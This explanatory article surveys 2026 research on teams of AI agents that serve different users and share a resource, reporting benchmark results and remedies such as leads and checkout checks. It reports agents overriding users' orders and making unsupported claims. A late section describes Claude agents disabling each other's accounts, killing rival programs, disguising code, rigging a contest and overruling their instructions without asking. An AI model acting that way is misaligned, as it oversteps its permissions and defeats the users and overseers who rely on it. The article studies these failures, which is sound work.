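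These models are old, and current ones would probably write valid workflows more reliably. But the test is weak evidence about large projects, because the whole problem was known before the planner started. In a software project, an agent may discover halfway through that the work needs another specialist or a different division of tasks. A workflow can call the planner as one of its steps, so it could in principle plan one stage, carry it out and then plan the next. Each stage would be free of deadlock, but agents could not change its structure while it ran. LATTE allows such changes by letting workers add newly discovered tasks to a shared graph.

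## Agents that serve different users and share a resource

The agents in a workflow or task graph usually work towards one goal, so if two of them conflict, at least one has misunderstood the task or is using outdated information. Agents that serve different users can conflict even when each is right about what its user wants.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) describes four researchers who share a computing cluster for one night, with a budget of 100 million output tokens. Nadia needs 72 million for tests that will decide whether a product can launch, and Viktor needs 54 million for ten experiments for a paper. Omar has routine tests that would use 72 million, and Rosa has a 90-million-token job that can wait until Friday. Even if Omar and Rosa run nothing that night, Nadia and Viktor need 126 million between them, which exceeds the budget.

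Somebody has to decide whose work matters most, because these requests would be incompatible even with better information. A lock would give the tokens to whoever claimed them first, and any order of the four would satisfy serializability.

One agent acting for all four researchers would face the same choice. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing systems are designed to satisfy one dominant user. But a single agent has all the requests in one context, so it can at least compare them.

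### Four environments with simulated users

Paliskara and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, built 77 scenarios in four environments. They are releasing all but the merge queue as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

| Environment | Shared resource | Scenarios | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cluster | Token budget for one night | 25 | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible plan |
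| Clinic | Appointment calendar | 24 | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked |
| Group orders and trips | One order or booking | 25 | Whether the result honours one user's particular request |
| Merge queue | Testing time before a software release | 3 | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible plan |

In each scenario, the researchers compared a single agent that served everyone with a team of agents that each served one user. Agents in a team could exchange messages, except in "silent" teams. The models were Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-max from Alibaba. Only the Claude models ran in the merge queue, and the results for group orders leave out Qwen.

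Software simulated the users. Cluster users sent scripted messages, and Claude Opus 5 answered any question the script did not cover. Clinic callers had fixed answers on seven topics.

The clinic scenarios come in two versions. In one, a 77-year-old man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls to say he has just started an antibiotic and needs a blood test the same day. In the other, he only asks to move next week's test, and his daughter mentions the antibiotic to a different agent while calling about her inhaler. No slot is free, so an agent has to give him a routine patient's appointment and find that patient another one. The clinic's rules put medical need first, so the agents only have to recognise the need and act on it.

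### Results by environment and team size

The single agent did better overall than the team in all four environments. On the cluster, it beat the team in 102 of 122 comparisons, each covering one scenario and one model. It won all 22 usable scenarios with Claude Opus 5 and 18 of 25 with Qwen. Its advantage was clear with eight or sixteen users, and teams also struggled in many of the four-user scenarios.

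The scores depend on values that the researchers assigned to each job and did not show to the agents. But when the researchers tried 1,000 other sets of values with the same order of priority, the number of scenarios the single agent won rarely changed by more than two for any model.

In group orders, a single Claude Opus 5 agent honoured the request in 88% of episodes, compared with 44% for a team. The figures for Sonnet 5 were 75% and 37%. In the hardest merge-queue scenario, a single agent reached 79% of the best possible value with either model, while teams reached 65% with Opus 5 and 55% with Sonnet 5. The gap was smaller in the two easier scenarios, where single agents reached 98% to 100% and teams 89% to 91%.

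In the clinic, teams of Sonnet 5 agents missed the deadline for 13% of urgent patients when callers gave all the facts at once, and for 55% when the facts were scattered. Opus 5 teams missed it for about a quarter in both versions. Missing facts explain only some of these failures, because in 57% of the Opus 5 failures with scattered facts, one agent had all the relevant facts before the team's last action for that patient. The design of the clinic comparison favours the single agent, because the researchers selected scenarios in which a single Sonnet 5 agent could reach an 80% success rate.

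Silent teams collapsed completely in two of the environments, so messages clearly helped, even if they did not close the gap.

### How the teams failed

Every job on the cluster starts automatically. In the example with Nadia and Viktor, the jobs together use 320,000 tokens a minute, which would exhaust the budget in a little over five hours, and each job needs fifteen hours to finish. If no agent intervened, Nadia, Viktor and Omar would end up with 90 jobs that were each about a third complete, and no results.

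At least one agent therefore has to pause or cancel work early. But an agent that pauses its own user's jobs mainly leaves more tokens for the other agents, which may be why so many waited. In larger teams, a smaller share of the agents acted. In 96% of the episodes with sixteen GPT-5.6 Terra agents, no agent tried to act during the final third of the night.

The group orders failed in other ways. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. Darius has coeliac disease, but he has left his agent a note not to spend the shared budget on certified gluten-free dishes for him. He wants a salad and potatoes for $15.40, so that the others can eat properly. Their main courses cost $76.50, which brings the total to $91.90. Everyone can have what they want, but only if the agents follow the note.

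Suppose Elena's agent opens the cart, so only it can check out. Darius's agent adds the two side dishes and sends a message explaining them, but Elena's agent won't receive the message until its current turn ends. It sees two side dishes, decides they can't be a whole dinner, and tells the others that Darius would prefer a main course. A second $25.50 chicken would bring the total to $102, so Elena's agent also replaces Tomas's salmon with something cheaper. The message arrives after it has checked out.

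This sequence is invented, but each kind of mistake in it was common. *Overrides*, edits that went against the user's request, occurred in 65% to 77% of team episodes, depending on the model. Agents had restored the request by checkout in 45% of the affected Opus 5 episodes and 36% of the Sonnet 5 ones. One Sonnet 5 episode contained 519 overrides, which suggests a livelock in which agents kept reversing each other's edits.

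Unsupported claims about a person occurred in 58% of Opus 5 episodes and 53% of Sonnet 5 episodes. Claude Opus 5 judged the episodes, and the researchers did not compare its verdicts with human judgments. They also did not establish that overrides or false claims caused the poor results.

Across the four models, in 94% to 99% of completed orders, the agent that checked out either belonged to the user who made the request or had been sent the request by another agent. But the request was in that agent's context at checkout in only 47% to 67% of completed orders. Orders honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it was not. Agents could look up their message history before checking out, but were not required to.

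### Leaders and priority orders

On the cluster, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead that had no jobs of its own. In one version, only the lead could change jobs, so it acted as a central coordinator with an exclusive lock on the whole cluster. In the other, the lead made the decisions, but every agent could still change jobs. Both versions improved the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Adding rules, such as releasing unused budget and not reopening decisions, changed the average by less than one point.

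Part of this gain may come from the lead's instructions, which were to put the budget where it would do the most good per token and not to aim for equal shares. The single agent's instructions were only to do its best for everyone. The Sonnet 5 results are less reliable because errors at the model provider removed 207 of the 500 episodes in which only a basic lead could change jobs. A lead can also help when nobody's interests conflict. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) found that agents with a shared goal tended to leave safety problems to each other, and that appointing a safety lead countered this.

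The merge queue shows more clearly what a lead needs. In the hardest scenario, four users each want a change in the next release. Testing all four would take 130 minutes, but only 105 remain, so one user's change has to be left out. The table shows how much of the best possible value each arrangement achieved.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 79% | 79% |
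| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team with a charter to treat the changes as one release | 81% | 58% |
| Team that knows the priority order | 97% | 67% |
| Same, and the lowest-ranked agent must stand down | 83% | 95% |
| Team with a lead and the priority order | 45% | 67% |
| Same, and the lead drops the lowest-ranked change at once | 95% | 96% |

Adding a lead without guidance made the teams worse, perhaps because it gave the agents another agent to consult but no more information about what mattered. The priority order supplies that information by showing each agent which others it should give way to, as the fixed ranks in CoAgent do. But the lowest-ranked agent can still start its tests and use up time that the others need. The team can prevent this by dropping that agent's change before any agent uses the resource.

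The four arrangements with a priority order had only four or five episodes each, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance. These remedies helped less in the two easier scenarios, where teams already did well, and sometimes lowered the result.

### Reading messages before placing an order

For group orders, the researchers reran failed team episodes with different controls in the ordering software. The table gives the share of reruns that honoured the request.

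| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No checkout with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| Same, plus notes on each order and approval by each user's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The unchanged reruns in the first row were necessary because many failed episodes succeeded on a second try without any help. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued a larger share of failed episodes than rerunning them unchanged, by about 28 percentage points with Opus 5 and 32 with Sonnet 5. The check resembles validation in optimistic concurrency control, but it only ensures that the agent has received the messages, and the agent can still ignore them.

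Also requiring every user's agent to approve the final order may have helped a little more, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Written rules worked less well. The researchers told new teams, among other house rules, not to change another person's items without permission and not to check out until everyone had ordered. The share of orders that honoured the request rose from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5, still well below a single agent's share. More than 90% of the time, agents that overrode another person's items still did so before that person's agent had sent any message. Du and colleagues' coding teams likewise did better when software enforced the rules.

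Instructions can also describe an operation that the system doesn't provide. In the clinic, one rule required agents to cancel a routine appointment and book the urgent patient in a single step, before another agent could take the free slot. A database would do this as one transaction, but here it depended on the agent following the rule. Paliskara and colleagues list explicit procedures among the remedies that worked, although each remedy suited a particular environment.

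A lead supplies a decision, which the cluster teams lacked. At Darius's dinner, the users' wishes were compatible, and a lead that had not read the message would still have ordered the wrong food. On the cluster, reading every message would not have created more tokens. The merge queue needed a priority order and a way to make the lowest-ranked agent stop, and having a lead does not automatically provide either.

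### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes another experiment, in which the agents could not divide the resource. Three copies of a Claude model each had four hours to convert the same running Python program into a different language. At first, they did not know about each other.

The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their code as another agent's. The agents kept replacing each other's versions, which is a livelock, and some ended it by locking the others out. In other runs, all but one agent gave up, or all three agreed to a truce.

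There were 120 episodes per model. Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of theirs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. Greater capability did not always mean more restraint, because Mythos agents often locked out the others before agreeing to a truce.

In many of the truces, agents cleaned up their malicious code and asked a person to intervene. Some Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents eventually gave up their assigned tasks. The agents reached a consensus, but they overruled two of the three original instructions without asking anyone.

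Agents can damage a shared resource without hostility. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs. Anthropic attributes such failures to the similarity of the agents, which tend to make the same bad decision at the same time.

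Even a shared goal and a leader did not guarantee cooperation. In an Anthropic experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents spent twelve hours building a fantasy game, using a discussion forum and a shared repository. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. With 80 agents, teams running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 sets of changes, respectively, but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely by avoiding each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files.

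### From simulated users to real ones

Agents that serve different users already share resources outside the laboratory. Paliskara and colleagues cite a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add food to one cart, and Slack channels where team members work alongside coding agents. The simulated tasks therefore resemble real ones in form, but their users are much simpler than real users.

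Rosa, for example, admits that her job can wait until Friday. A real user might exaggerate the urgency to get more of the budget, and a lead that ranks jobs by what users say would reward the exaggeration. Real users could also talk to each other, appeal to a manager, or stop trusting an agent that had changed their order. Some of these reactions would make conflicts easier to settle and others would make them worse, but the experiments don't measure these effects.

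The failure rates also depend on technical choices. In the group orders, messages reached a busy agent only after its turn, and a product that delivered them sooner might have fewer premature checkouts. The Claude agents ran without extended reasoning in two environments, and the researchers did not request it in the other two. Each team used only one model. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less alike because they will have different backgrounds and come from different companies. These differences could reduce the flooding seen in the job queue, but could also make it harder for agents to settle on a common convention.

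Testing such variations takes a lot of compute. *Worse Together* reports that a Claude Opus 5 team processes about 3.4 billion tokens in one run through all 74 MAMUBench scenarios.

The remedies also differ in who could introduce them. A research group can appoint a lead for its cluster or publish an order of priority, but when the agents' users have no common employer, there may be nobody with the authority to do either. A check for unread messages needs no such authority, because the company that runs the ordering service can build it into the checkout.
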